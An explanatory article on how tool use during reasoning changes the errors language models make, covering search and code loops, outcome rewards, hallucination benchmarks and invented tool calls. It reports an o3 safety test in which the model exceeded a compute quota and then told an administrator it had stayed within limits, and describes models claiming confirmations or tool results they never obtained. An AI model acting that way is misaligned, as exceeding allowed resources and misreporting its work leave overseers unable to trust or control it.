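# How tool use during reasoning changes the errors a language model makes

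## How a model uses tools while it reasons

Tool use during reasoning means that a language model calls other programs while it is still working out an answer. It may search the web, run code or query a database, then use the result as it continues. This changes the mistakes it makes. A model with a calculator is unlikely to get a long division wrong, but it can still set up the wrong division, misread the result, or tell the user about a calculation it never ran.

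A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each token according to probabilities that depend on all the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out its working before it answers. OpenAI's *Managing Function Calls With Reasoning Models*, a guide for programmers, describes such models as "producing a long internal chain of thought before responding to the user". This further training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make what it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

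A tool gives a model information from outside its training, which longer reasoning alone does not supply. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) calls chain-of-thought reasoning "a static black box" because the model draws only on its own internal representations. According to the paper, this can lead the model to invent facts and let early mistakes spread through later steps.

### The loop

A language model can only write text, so a separate program has to open web pages or run code for it. The model requests these actions by writing a tool call, which is text between two markers that developers have chosen. The program detects the markers, carries out the request, and adds the result, called the tool return, to the text that the model will continue.

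*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this program in about twenty lines of pseudocode for a model with a search engine. The model generates tokens until it writes the marker that closes a search query, the marker that closes an answer, or the token that ends the text. If there is a query, the program sends it to the search engine, inserts the returned passages into the text between two other markers, and restarts generation from there. If there is an answer, the run ends. If there is neither, the program inserts a fixed message ("My action is not correct. Let me rethink.") and lets the model continue. A cap on the number of rounds prevents endless searching. The model takes no part in the search itself and only receives a longer text to continue from.

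The whole record of a run, in order, is its trajectory. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, write it as a sequence of triples, one for each round: some reasoning $r$, a call $c$ and a return $o$. With $Q$ for the user's question, $M$ for the model, $E$ for the environment that executes calls and $T_t$ for the trajectory after round $t$:

$$(r_t, c_t) \sim M(Q, T_{t-1}), \qquad o_t = E(c_t), \qquad T_t = T_{t-1} \cup \{(r_t, c_t, o_t)\}$$

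The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples the reasoning and the call from its probabilities, so a second run of the same question may go differently. The return involves no such sampling by the model, since $E$ computes it outside. (Writing $o = E(c)$ simplifies a little. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, use a code environment that keeps its variables from one call to the next, so there the return also depends on earlier calls.)

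Take an invented town that grew from 480,000 people to 516,000 between two censuses. A user who knows neither figure asks by what percentage it grew. A sound run might look like this:

| Round | Reasoning $r$ | Call $c$ | Return $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need both census figures first. | Search: the town's population at the last two censuses | A page giving 480,000 for 2010 and 516,000 for 2020 |
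| 2 | Growth is the increase divided by the earlier figure. | Code: (516000 − 480000) / 480000 | 0.075 |

The model then writes its answer: the town grew by 7.5%, from 480,000 to 516,000, according to the page it found.

The model wrote all the text in this run except the last column, the user's question and any instructions that came with it. (The fixed sentence in Search-R1 also belongs in the last column, as a kind of error message.) Software that trains such a model has to track which tokens the model wrote. Jin and colleagues label each token 1 if the model generated it and 0 if it came from the search engine, and compute the training updates from only the tokens labeled 1. The model generates those tokens one at a time, just as it does without tools. They include the decision to call a tool, the wording of the call, the reading of the result and the report to the user, and any of these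 can be wrong.

A model can write text that looks just like a tool's output, so the text alone does not show which of them produced it. Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on examples with code execution, then ran it with no tool attached. It wrote programs, made up their outputs and went on reasoning from those. Only a record of what was executed, kept by the program running the model, can distinguish a real output from an imitation.

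A claim is grounded when a tool return in the trajectory supports it. The 7.5% figure above is grounded in two returns. A grounded claim can still be false, because the page a tool returns may contain a wrong figure. A confabulation is a plausible statement that the model presents as something it knows, found or did, without any basis. A figure that the model correctly remembers from training is ungrounded but not necessarily a confabulation. If the model writes "according to the census table I just opened" in a run where it opened no table, that is a confabulation even if the figure is right.

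### From prompts to reinforcement learning

The early methods mostly left the model unchanged and put worked examples in its input, which is called prompting. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model write the solution to a word problem as a Python program. An interpreter ran the program once, at the end, and its output was the answer, so nothing went back to the model. ReAct returned tool results to the model as it reasoned. For one set of questions, Yao and colleagues gave a large Google model six handwritten examples, each a series of thoughts, actions and observations. The model could take three actions: fetch the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, find a string in the article, or finish with an answer. Counting failures by hand, they found fewer invented facts but more faulty reasoning than without the tool. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues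 (2023) trained the model itself to use tools. Their model inserted candidate calls into ordinary text, software executed them, and a filter kept only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. Training on the filtered text taught the model when a call helps, although their tests allowed at most one call per input.

Developers next applied reinforcement learning to whole trajectories. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), earlier developers either wrote the order of steps into the prompt by hand or taught it through supervision, and the newer method replaced both with a single reward for the outcome. Search-R1 did this for search in March 2025. *ReTool* (2025) did it for code a month later, and its training loop returned the interpreter's error messages to the model along with successful results. On 16 April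 2025 OpenAI (2025) released o3, an early widely used model that calls tools inside its chain of thought. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason about when to use a tool as well as how, and the model could combine searches, code and image operations in sequence within one answer. Willison, in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a short commentary on the release, pointed out that models had already been using tools for some time and that using them within the chain of thought was new. OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT.

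### What a reward for the final answer checks

Search-R1 uses a simple scoring rule. The model's final answer gets a score of 1 if it matches a stored correct answer character for character, and 0 otherwise. In the town example, the stored answer would be "7.5%".

Cheng and colleagues describe a common way to train on that score, which is to run the same question several times and compare the runs. Each run's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model attempts the town question eight times and four attempts end in 7.5%. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the four successful runs get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. This advantage applies to every token the model wrote in the run. A careless search query in a successful run gets the same +1 as the division that produced the right answer, and a good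 query in a failed run gets −1. The method doesn't assess the queries themselves, so it relies on good queries turning up in successful runs more often than bad ones do over many thousands of questions.

There are decent reasons to accept this. Nobody has to label the individual steps, and the model can exploit a reward for intermediate behaviour. *ReTool* leaves out a reward for code that runs without errors to prevent such exploitation, and Cheng and colleagues leave out a reward for calling the tool at all, partly for the same reason.

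In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) graded three links in the trajectories of search models trained on outcome rewards: whether each query follows from the thought before it, whether the next thought uses the search results properly, and whether the final answer follows from the last thought. On the second link, a Search-R1 model with 7 billion parameters scored only 0.564 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining two or more Wikipedia passages. In over four cases out of ten, the thought after a search ignored the results, contradicted them or claimed more than they supported. The best model they tested scored 0.586.

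Accuracy was a poor guide to how well a model used what its tool returned. On a set of simpler questions, Search-R1 answered 48.0% correctly and DeSA-7B 46.8%, but their scores for using the returned results were 0.685 and 0.255. Models that earn similar outcome rewards can therefore differ greatly in how they use evidence.

Another language model, acting as judge, assigned these scores, and they shouldn't be treated as accurate to the third decimal. A second automatic grader agreed with the judge in roughly 85% of the Search-R1 cases on HotpotQA. For the link between its last thought and its answer, the same model scored 0.774 on a test that looks for the answer's words in the thought and 0.461 on a stricter test of logical support. The models are also small and date from 2025. Still, a gap as wide as the one between 0.685 and 0.255 is hard to attribute to the grader.

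Rewarding only the outcome still seems to reinforce some checking along the way. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to judge other models' trajectories with a reward only for the final verdict, and they also got better at locating the first wrong step. The gains were smaller for tool-using tasks than for mathematics. The paper offers a plausible explanation. Judging a mathematical answer usually requires checking each step of the derivation, but a search often fails because the model never made a query it needed or found too little evidence to decide the matter, and then no single step is clearly invalid. Rewarding the links directly also seems to work. When Zhou and colleagues added their grades to the training reward, the model's use of returns was around 14% better than that of a comparable Search-R1 model, and accuracy rose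 as well.

### Six points at which a run can fail

*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists three decisions in a search run: whether and when to search, how to word the query, and how to use the results. Using the results involves two steps, reading them and continuing the reasoning from them. For the question about the town, errors can therefore occur in six places: these four steps, the results themselves, and the final report.

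The model may mistakenly answer without calling a tool. For example, it may write down 470,000 and 516,000 from memory, work out the growth correctly for those figures, and answer 9.8%. A call starts only if the model produces the marker that opens one as its next token. To get more calls, Schick and colleagues let Toolformer start one whenever that marker was among the ten most probable tokens, not just when it was the most probable. A model can also make a call that the question did not need, or call a tool that cannot help.

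A model can also make mistakes when it writes the tool call. Suppose the search goes well but the code divides the increase by the later figure, 516,000, instead of the earlier one. The interpreter correctly returns 0.0698, and the model reports 7.0% to the user. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that running a program relieves the model of the arithmetic but not of stating the problem, and mistakes in that statement carry through to the result. Cheng and colleagues give a real example from competition mathematics. A model counted arrangements by hand and got 75.625, which is impossible because a count must be a whole number. It then wrote a program with the same faulty assumptions. The program rounded down without warning, which removed the only visible sign of the error, and the model answered 75. The correct count was 88.

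A tool can return false information even when everything the model wrote is correct. For example, if the web page it finds has two digits swapped and gives 561,000 for the later census, the model wrongly answers 16.9%. Search is much more prone to this error than code execution, because a given calculation has a fixed result while a web page can contain anything.

The model then reads the tool's output, which it can misinterpret or ignore. If the interpreter returns 0.075, the model may read it as 0.075 per cent, which is a hundred times too small. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model first reasoned that the answer was 18, then received the correct value of 17 from its own code, but still answered 18.

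A model can also make a mistake after reading a tool result correctly. Suppose the model has its figure of 7.5% but searches once more. It finds an estimate of 522,000 for a year after the second census, uses this in place of the census figure, and reports growth of 8.75% between the censuses. Neither page is false, and the model read both correctly. The mistake is in replacing one figure with the other, so a reader who checks each result separately will not find it.

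The last place an error can enter is the model's final report. In the town example, the model correctly answers 7.5% but adds that it confirmed the figure with the national statistics office. The trajectory contains one search and one division, and no such confirmation. An outcome reward still gives this run full marks because the number matches, and a user who sees only the final message can't tell it from the sound run. OpenAI's system card for o3 describes a false report from a safety test, in which the model raised a computing quota from 100 to 500 credits and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit.

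## Errors that tools remove

A model that reasons only in text has to calculate by writing out each step and supply facts from memory. A code interpreter can do the calculations and a search engine can supply the facts, and each removes a different class of error. An interpreter is a verification tool because it returns the determinate result of an operation, while a search engine is an evidence tool because what it returns may be false.

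### Why these errors arise without tools

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, illustrate calculation in text with the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. The same short program can compute any number in the sequence, but a model without an interpreter has to write out every sum up to the one it needs. In Lin and Xu's sample text, the model writes 4 + 2 = 6 for the fifth number, rechecks, makes another wrong sum, and then arrives at 5.

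A model has many chances to make a mistake in a long calculation. Suppose it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects its mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, it will finish 100 steps without one in about 90% of runs, but 1,000 steps in only about 37%. These figures are too pessimistic for reasoning models, which go back and correct themselves. But rechecking takes more text, and the model can make mistakes in that too.

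Errors in remembered facts have other causes. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that could use a web browser, describes some false statements, such as common misconceptions, as "imitative falsehoods", which the training objective rewards. A model learns to continue text the way people write it, so if people often repeat a misconception, training rewards the model for repeating it. More data and computing power therefore don't help. Training doesn't reward other false statements. In the town example, a model that writes 470,000 for the first census has failed to learn the correct figure, perhaps because few pages in its training data contained it.

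The browsing model seemed to produce fewer falsehoods of both sorts than GPT-3 did. *WebGPT* attributes the drop in misconceptions to a preference for reliable sources, which came partly from the search engine's filtering and partly from instructions. Web access alone can't explain the drop, since the web is full of misconceptions. With one prompt, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of questions, whereas the browsing model almost always tried to answer and sometimes quoted unreliable sources.

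### A proof that tools extend a model's reach

Lin and Xu set out to prove that a model with a tool can solve problems that the same model can't solve in text alone. They start from Wu and colleagues' theorem that reinforcement learning can never lead a model to a trajectory that had zero probability before training.

Let $x$ be a question and $y$ a trajectory. Write $q_{\text{text}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model produces $y$ without tools, and $p_{\text{TIR}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it does so with a tool (TIR stands for tool-integrated reasoning). The support of a model is the set of all trajectories with a probability above zero. Language models give a minute probability to almost any string, so this set contains a great deal that no one will ever see. The theorem therefore uses a threshold $\varepsilon$ and counts only the trajectories that reach it:

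$$\operatorname{supp}_\varepsilon(p) = \{\, y : p(y \mid x) \ge \varepsilon \,\}$$

It states that for some threshold and some family of problems, the text-only set lies strictly inside the tool-integrated one:

$$\operatorname{supp}_\varepsilon(q_{\text{text}}) \subset \operatorname{supp}_\varepsilon(p_{\text{TIR}})$$

Lin and Xu's proof has two halves. One shows that a model with a tool can still write anything the text-only model can, because it can write without calling the tool.

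To show that something is gained, they construct a task that no amount of reasoning can solve. The answer is the output of a random oracle $H$, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of $m$ bits for each new input and repeats the same string if it gets the same input again. A model connected to the box can just ask. A model without it has to guess, and guesses correctly with probability $2^{-m}$. Take a trajectory $y^*$ that contains the correct string. Both systems use the same language model, so they differ only in how the string gets there:

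$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = p_{\text{TIR}}(y^* \mid x) \cdot 2^{-m}$$

If the string is only 20 bits long, a trajectory that the model produces once in a hundred runs with the tool would appear about once in a hundred million runs without it. Any threshold between those two probabilities puts $y^*$ in one set but not the other.

The first half of the proof shows only that the tool-using model can write every text-only solution with probability above zero, but the theorem requires a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. This gap doesn't matter if the tool only changes what happens after a call, because a run without calls then has the same probability with or without the tool. In practice, developers also describe the tool in the model's input or train the model to use it, and either can make a good text-only solution less likely.

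### The argument from token budgets

Few real calculations resemble a random oracle. Lin and Xu mention SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, as a practical counterpart, but it is a published procedure that a model could in principle carry out without a tool. They therefore need a second argument, about length.

A strategy is feasible under a token budget if the model can produce at least one trajectory that carries it out within that budget. The count includes the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from tools. Lin and Xu argue that for any budget, there is a problem size beyond which the written-out version of an algorithm no longer fits but the program for it still does. For example, a loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of Python, but writing out the checks in prose takes at least ten million tokens. Responses in their experiments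 were limited to 16,384 tokens, so a text-only model could check less than 0.2% of the numbers.

This is a more realistic account of what an interpreter is good for, but the program stays short only if the data doesn't have to pass through the model. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which a single library call can solve. But its table of coefficients has a million entries, and if those arrive in the prompt, they use up the token budget just as the working would. The program has to read them from a file or generate them.

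The argument also concerns carrying out a particular algorithm, and a model can sometimes get the answer without doing that. For example, a loop can add up the whole numbers from one to ten million, but the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the same sum in one line of text. An interpreter removes the most errors where no such shortcut exists or the model doesn't find it.

### What the proof assumes about the tool

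In the random-oracle task, the correct answer is whatever the box returns, so the box can't be wrong. A Python interpreter is almost as reliable. In a run that Lin and Xu print, the model used the interpreter to find the roots of $z^3 + 2z^2 + 2z + 4$, two of which have a real part of exactly zero. The interpreter returned about $1.67 \times 10^{-16}$ for the real part, because computers store such numbers only approximately, and the model correctly treated this as zero. More serious errors occur before the call, because the interpreter runs the code it gets even if the model based that code on faulty assumptions, as in the competition problem from the previous section.

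Lin and Xu extend their argument informally to search. A passage that the model could not have guessed corresponds to the oracle's string, and the less of it the model could have predicted, the more the search adds. On this account, searching should help a lot with facts the model never learned but little with those it already recalls reliably. They add that the theorem still holds if a tool's results vary, as when search rankings fluctuate, as long as some useful passages come back with reasonable probability.

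That is correct about which solutions the model can reach, but the definition of support also includes wrong trajectories. Given the misprinted census page from the town example, the model can easily arrive at a growth of 16.9%, an answer it would hardly ever have guessed. By the same proof, an evidence tool lets the model reach new errors as well as new solutions.

### What the model does with the tool

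A proof that something is possible doesn't show how often it happens, so Lin and Xu tested this by using reinforcement learning to train a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with a Python interpreter. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The problems came from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 especially hard olympiad problems.

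| Test set | 1 attempt, text only | 1 attempt, with Python | 256 attempts, text only | 256 attempts, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

Training may account for part of the gap at one attempt, because the model with Python had been trained on 10,000 problems, while the text-only model appears to be Qwen3-8B as Alibaba released it. This difference matters less at 256 attempts. Earlier work that Lin and Xu cite found that reinforcement learning in text alone improves a model's first attempt but often narrows the range of problems it can solve in many attempts, which would make the released model a fair comparison there.

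Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gaps at 256 attempts are only two problems in one year and three in the other. Omni-MATH-512 is larger and gives stronger evidence. Of its problems, 15.4% were solved only by the model with Python, and 1.8% (about nine problems) only by the text-only model.

Better arithmetic explains only part of this gain. Lin and Xu had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how easily a standard algorithm could solve each problem. The gap was widest for the problems best suited to an algorithm, but even among the most abstract ones the model with Python solved about 9% more in 256 attempts. Sometimes it used reasoning to turn a problem into one that a program could solve. For example, one problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers up to 100 allow a certain kind of polygon to exist. The model derived an equation that the sides must satisfy, then wrote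 a program to test all 10,000 pairs, which are too many to work through in prose.

Other models rarely call the tool. Cheng and colleagues gave the same Qwen3 models a set of hard competition problems called BeyondAIME, with and without Python. The 30-billion-parameter reasoning model made essentially no calls over 400 runs with the tool available, but its accuracy fell from 66.0% without the tool to 58.0% with it. The share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts fell from 79% to 68%. The interpreter's output can't have caused these drops, because there was almost none. A version of the model without the long reasoning called the tool 1.38 times per run on average, and its accuracy fell further, from 51.3% to 39.5%. So offering a tool can in practice make a model less likely to produce the text-only solutions that are assumed to be safe in the proof.

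Training helps, though not at once. Cheng and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on worked examples from a stronger model. They chose problems on which the stronger model did much better with Python than without. Accuracy with the tool rose from 50.3% to 53.5%, still slightly below the 54.3% the model had scored without the tool before training. On HMMT, another competition, the same training raised accuracy with the tool from 58.3% to 75.0%.

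Calling the tool more often doesn't by itself remove more errors. When Lin and Xu changed their training to favour early use of code, the model's rounds of code per problem on AIME 2025 rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and its first call came after about 1,000 tokens instead of about 4,000. Any change in accuracy was within the noise.

### Invented facts give way to other errors

The earliest detailed evidence on factual questions comes from ReAct, the 2022 method that lets a model look things up on Wikipedia. The work is old now, but few later experiments sorted errors by hand. Using questions from HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues sampled and labelled 100 ReAct runs and 100 runs of the model reasoning without Wikipedia. Half the runs in each set had right answers and half had wrong ones.

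| Label | Reasoning only | With Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| *Among right answers* | | |
| Reasoning and facts correct | 86% | 94% |
| Some reasoning or facts invented | 14% | 6% |
| *Among wrong answers* | | |
| Reasoning or facts invented | 56% | 0% |
| Faulty reasoning | 16% | 47% |
| Search found nothing useful | – | 23% |
| Answer right, but worded differently from the stored one | 28% | 29% |

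Invented facts caused more than half of the wrong answers without Wikipedia and none of the sampled wrong answers with it. However, 6% of the right answers with Wikipedia still contained invented facts. The sample had only about 50 wrong answers, so the true rate among wrong answers with Wikipedia could be as high as about 6%. The percentages for wrong answers add up to roughly 100, which suggests that each run received one label. If so, a run with both an invented fact and a worse problem may have been labeled only with the worse problem.

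The model answered 29.4% of the HotpotQA questions correctly by reasoning alone and 27.4% with Wikipedia, so accuracy did not improve. Combining these figures with the labels gives rough estimates for all runs, right and wrong. With Wikipedia, the share of runs containing something invented fell from about 44% to 2%, but the share with wrong answers from faulty reasoning rose from about 11% to 34%. Searches that found nothing useful led to wrong answers in another 17%.

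In many of the reasoning failures, the model repeated its earlier thoughts and searches and couldn't get out of the loop. Yao and colleagues found this pattern only when the model used the tool. They also suspected that the fixed alternation of thought, action and result left the model less free to plan, and that uninformative searches disrupted its reasoning. The tool was weak even for its time, since it needed the exact title of an article.

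On Fever, a test in which the model judges whether a claim is true, access to Wikipedia raised accuracy from 56.3% to 60.9%. True and false claims there may differ in a small detail, so looking the detail up helps. On HotpotQA, the highest accuracy, 35.1%, came from using search selectively. When ReAct reached no answer within seven steps, the model used a majority vote among 21 runs of reasoning alone. Without ReAct, the vote reached 33.4%.

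### Factual errors with browsing on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that came with that model, gives a more recent comparison of the same models with and without search. OpenAI used questions from two public tests. LongFact asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or about particular objects such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. The older model o3 graded the answers. It listed the factual claims in each answer, checked them on the web in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* give the share of claims that were wrong. The GPT-5 model in the table is the reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking.

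| Questions | GPT-5, browsing off | GPT-5, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing lowered the error rate in every row. It removed about three quarters of both models' errors in biographies, but only a quarter of o3's errors about concepts. Biographies probably benefit more because they consist of dates, places and positions held, which a model may never have learned but can find on a single page, whereas broad concepts appear in many training texts.

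The choice of model affected error rates more than browsing did. GPT-5 without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with it on all three sets of questions. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length, also did well offline. According to a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, GPT-4o got 1.1% of its claims about objects wrong without browsing, compared with 5.1% for o3 with browsing. So a high error rate may come from a model making claims it could have left out, rather than from lacking a source.

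These rates are per claim, so the chance that a whole answer contains an error is higher. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 30 claims has about a 26% chance of containing at least one error. The grader may also have missed some errors because it searched the same web as the models. If a model copied a false statement from a popular page, the grader might have found the same page and accepted the claim. This would make the error rates with browsing look too low without affecting the rates without browsing. Measuring the size of this effect would require human checking.

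Errors were more frequent on questions typical of real ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of claims were wrong for GPT-5's reasoning version and 12.7% for o3. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of GPT-5's answers and 22.0% of o3's. A language model with web access graded these answers too. People who independently checked its verdicts agreed in 75% of cases, and OpenAI's inspection of the disagreements suggested that the grader had usually caught errors that the people missed. OpenAI gives no matching figures with browsing off, so these numbers don't show how search affects errors on everyday questions. The totals may also include answers for which the model could have searched but didn't.

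Later documents drop this paired design or report only part of it. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports that with browsing on, the reasoning model gets under 1% of claims wrong in each of five fields, including law, tax and current news. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the company's latest flagship performed on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged one. This selection of conversations makes the test deliberately hard. The card's hallucination section compares models with each other, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from search.

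Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview's factual knowledge without search or other tools. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results, reports that the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, said it was unsure about 12.9%, and got the remaining 27% wrong. This measures how often the model is wrong from memory, and so how many errors a search engine might correct, but not how many it does correct.

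The independent evidence in the *Nature* article also covers only performance without internet access. Asai, a researcher, tested GPT-5 on scientific citations and found that it invented or garbled 39% of them, half GPT-4o's rate. A database lookup should fix such errors, although a model that finds the right paper can still attach it to the wrong claim.

### Claims that no search covered

A tool grounds only the claims that the model uses it to check, so the other claims in an answer may lack support even if search lowers the overall error rate. Suppose the model in the town example answers 7.5% and adds that most of the growth came from people moving in from nearby villages. It ran one search, for two census figures. The claim about the villages comes from the model's memory or is made up, but it appears in the same paragraph as the grounded figures, and the reader is likely to trust it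 just as much.

Systems built for web research often give unsupported answers or cite invalid sources. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of systems that search over many steps, found at least one of these faults in 23% of tasks for the best system, OpenAI's Deep Research, and in at least half of tasks for every other system. These figures can't be compared with the claim rates above, because one bad claim among fifty makes the whole task count as faulty but gives a claim rate of only 2%. They probably understate how often systems invent information, since invention may also cause errors that the count leaves out.

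Models can still hallucinate when given the right source. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small study of answers about documents that the user supplied, 12 of 40 answers contained at least one hallucination. One described lawmakers' response to a Chinese policy, which the cited document never mentioned. NotebookLM, a Google product that ties its answers to explicit citations, hallucinated in 2 of 15 answers, compared with 6 of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini. The paper suggests that citations keep a model closer to its source. That seems plausible, but with 15 answers each, the difference between NotebookLM and ChatGPT could easily be chance.

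## Calling tools that do not exist or do not fit

A model can make a mistake with a tool before the tool returns anything. It may call a tool that doesn't exist or a real one that can't do the job, both of which are forms of tool hallucination. It may also call a suitable tool with invented arguments (the values passed to the tool). In the town example, a model with only a calculator might call a census database it doesn't have, or enter two made-up population figures into the calculator. A model that edits software might try to open a file that doesn't exist.

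### Which bad calls go unnoticed

Whether an invented tool gets caught depends on the program that executes the calls. If the program rejects every name that isn't on its list of tools, the model gets an error message and can try something else. The program might instead check each call against the tool's schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts. According to *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026), a permissive check of this kind lets through every invented tool, because an invented tool has no schema to violate. The paper's benchmark covers ten classes of bad call, five of them for programs that keep a single list of tools. On those five, the schema check scored 0.56 out of 1 and rejecting unlisted names scored only 0.20, probably because the latter catches little besides invented names.

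If no program checks the model's output for tool calls, an invented call stays in the answer as text, and the model can go on to invent the result. Two small models in *ToolFailBench* (2026) made no calls that the test software could execute, yet some of their answers gave plausible figures and attributed them to a tool.

A call to a real tool that doesn't fit the task is harder to notice than a call to a tool that doesn't exist, because it runs and returns something. In an example from *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025), a user wants a vehicle to take another highway because of road works, but the only available tool updates the vehicle's sensor calibration. The model called it anyway, explaining that the calibration had to be up to date first, and made up the vehicle's identifier, "my_vehicle_id". A program that checks only the form of a call would run this one.

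A model that has no tool for a step may skip the step or call a tool that doesn't exist. In a test described in *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a user asked Qwen3-8B to refuel a car and start its engine, but the model had no function for refuelling. It started the engine without mentioning the fuel. When it had the function but not the amount of fuel to add, it asked the user. Another small model, xLAM-2-8b, had to buy shares without a function for placing orders, and called the missing function with correct arguments. When the test restored the function a turn later, the model called it again and created a duplicate order. People audited 78 of xLAM-2-8b's failures of this kind, and it had called a missing function in 92.3% of them. Under the rules of *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether models refrain from acting when they should, the right response is to say that the available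 tools can't do the task.

### 296 impossible requests

To test whether better reasoning makes tool hallucination more common, Yin and colleagues built SimpleToolHalluBench from the tools in an existing safety benchmark. ChatGPT-4o wrote two requests for each tool, and people removed any that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge. That left 296 tools with two requests each.

In the no-tool task, the request names a tool ("Please use the get_restaurant_address tool..."), but the model has no tools, and its instructions say only that it is a helpful assistant. In the distractor task, the request describes a job without naming a tool, and the model has one irrelevant tool. None of the requests in either task can be fulfilled. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses, and the hallucination rate is the share it marked as hallucinated.

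All the training experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the first, Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks in which the model thinks, calls tools and receives a reward for the outcome. They tested the model every 100 training steps. Its reward on held-out tasks rose during training, and so did both hallucination rates. By the end, the model hallucinated on 90.2% of the no-tool requests and on every distractor request.

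This might only show that rewarding tool calls teaches a model to call tools whenever it can. To test this, Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. The model got better at mathematics, and both hallucination rates rose again. This is probably their most interesting result, because nothing in the training rewarded a tool call.

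They next tested whether the thinking mattered or only the reinforcement learning. They repeated the tool training with the same data and settings, but the model did not think before calling a tool. The table gives the results, and those of two attempts to repair the fully trained model.

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | No-tool rate | Distractor rate | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
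| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to think, then call | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Think-then-call model with a warning in its instructions | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Think-then-call model after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

After training with thinking, the model's scores on two tests of instruction following fell by less than three points, and its score on a separate test of tool calling rose from 13.6 to 23.5, so the training did not simply make the model worse at following instructions.

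Finally, Yin and colleagues compared existing models that reason at length with similar ones that don't. Developers train a distilled model on the output of a stronger one, here DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B rows each show one model with thinking off and on.

| Models compared | No-tool rate, less reasoning | No-tool rate, more reasoning | Distractor rate, less reasoning | Distractor rate, more reasoning |
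|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard and distilled | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard and distilled | 62.5% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, standard and thinking versions | 3.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard and thinking versions | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
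| DeepSeek V3 and R1 (671 billion parameters) | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, standard and thinking versions (1 trillion) | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

### Is reasoning the cause?

All sixteen comparisons in the table go the same way, which is hard to attribute to chance. Larger models show the effect too, although only small models show the very large jumps. But most of the pairs differ in more than reasoning. For instance, DeepSeek built the distilled Qwen model from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, not from the standard model in the comparison.

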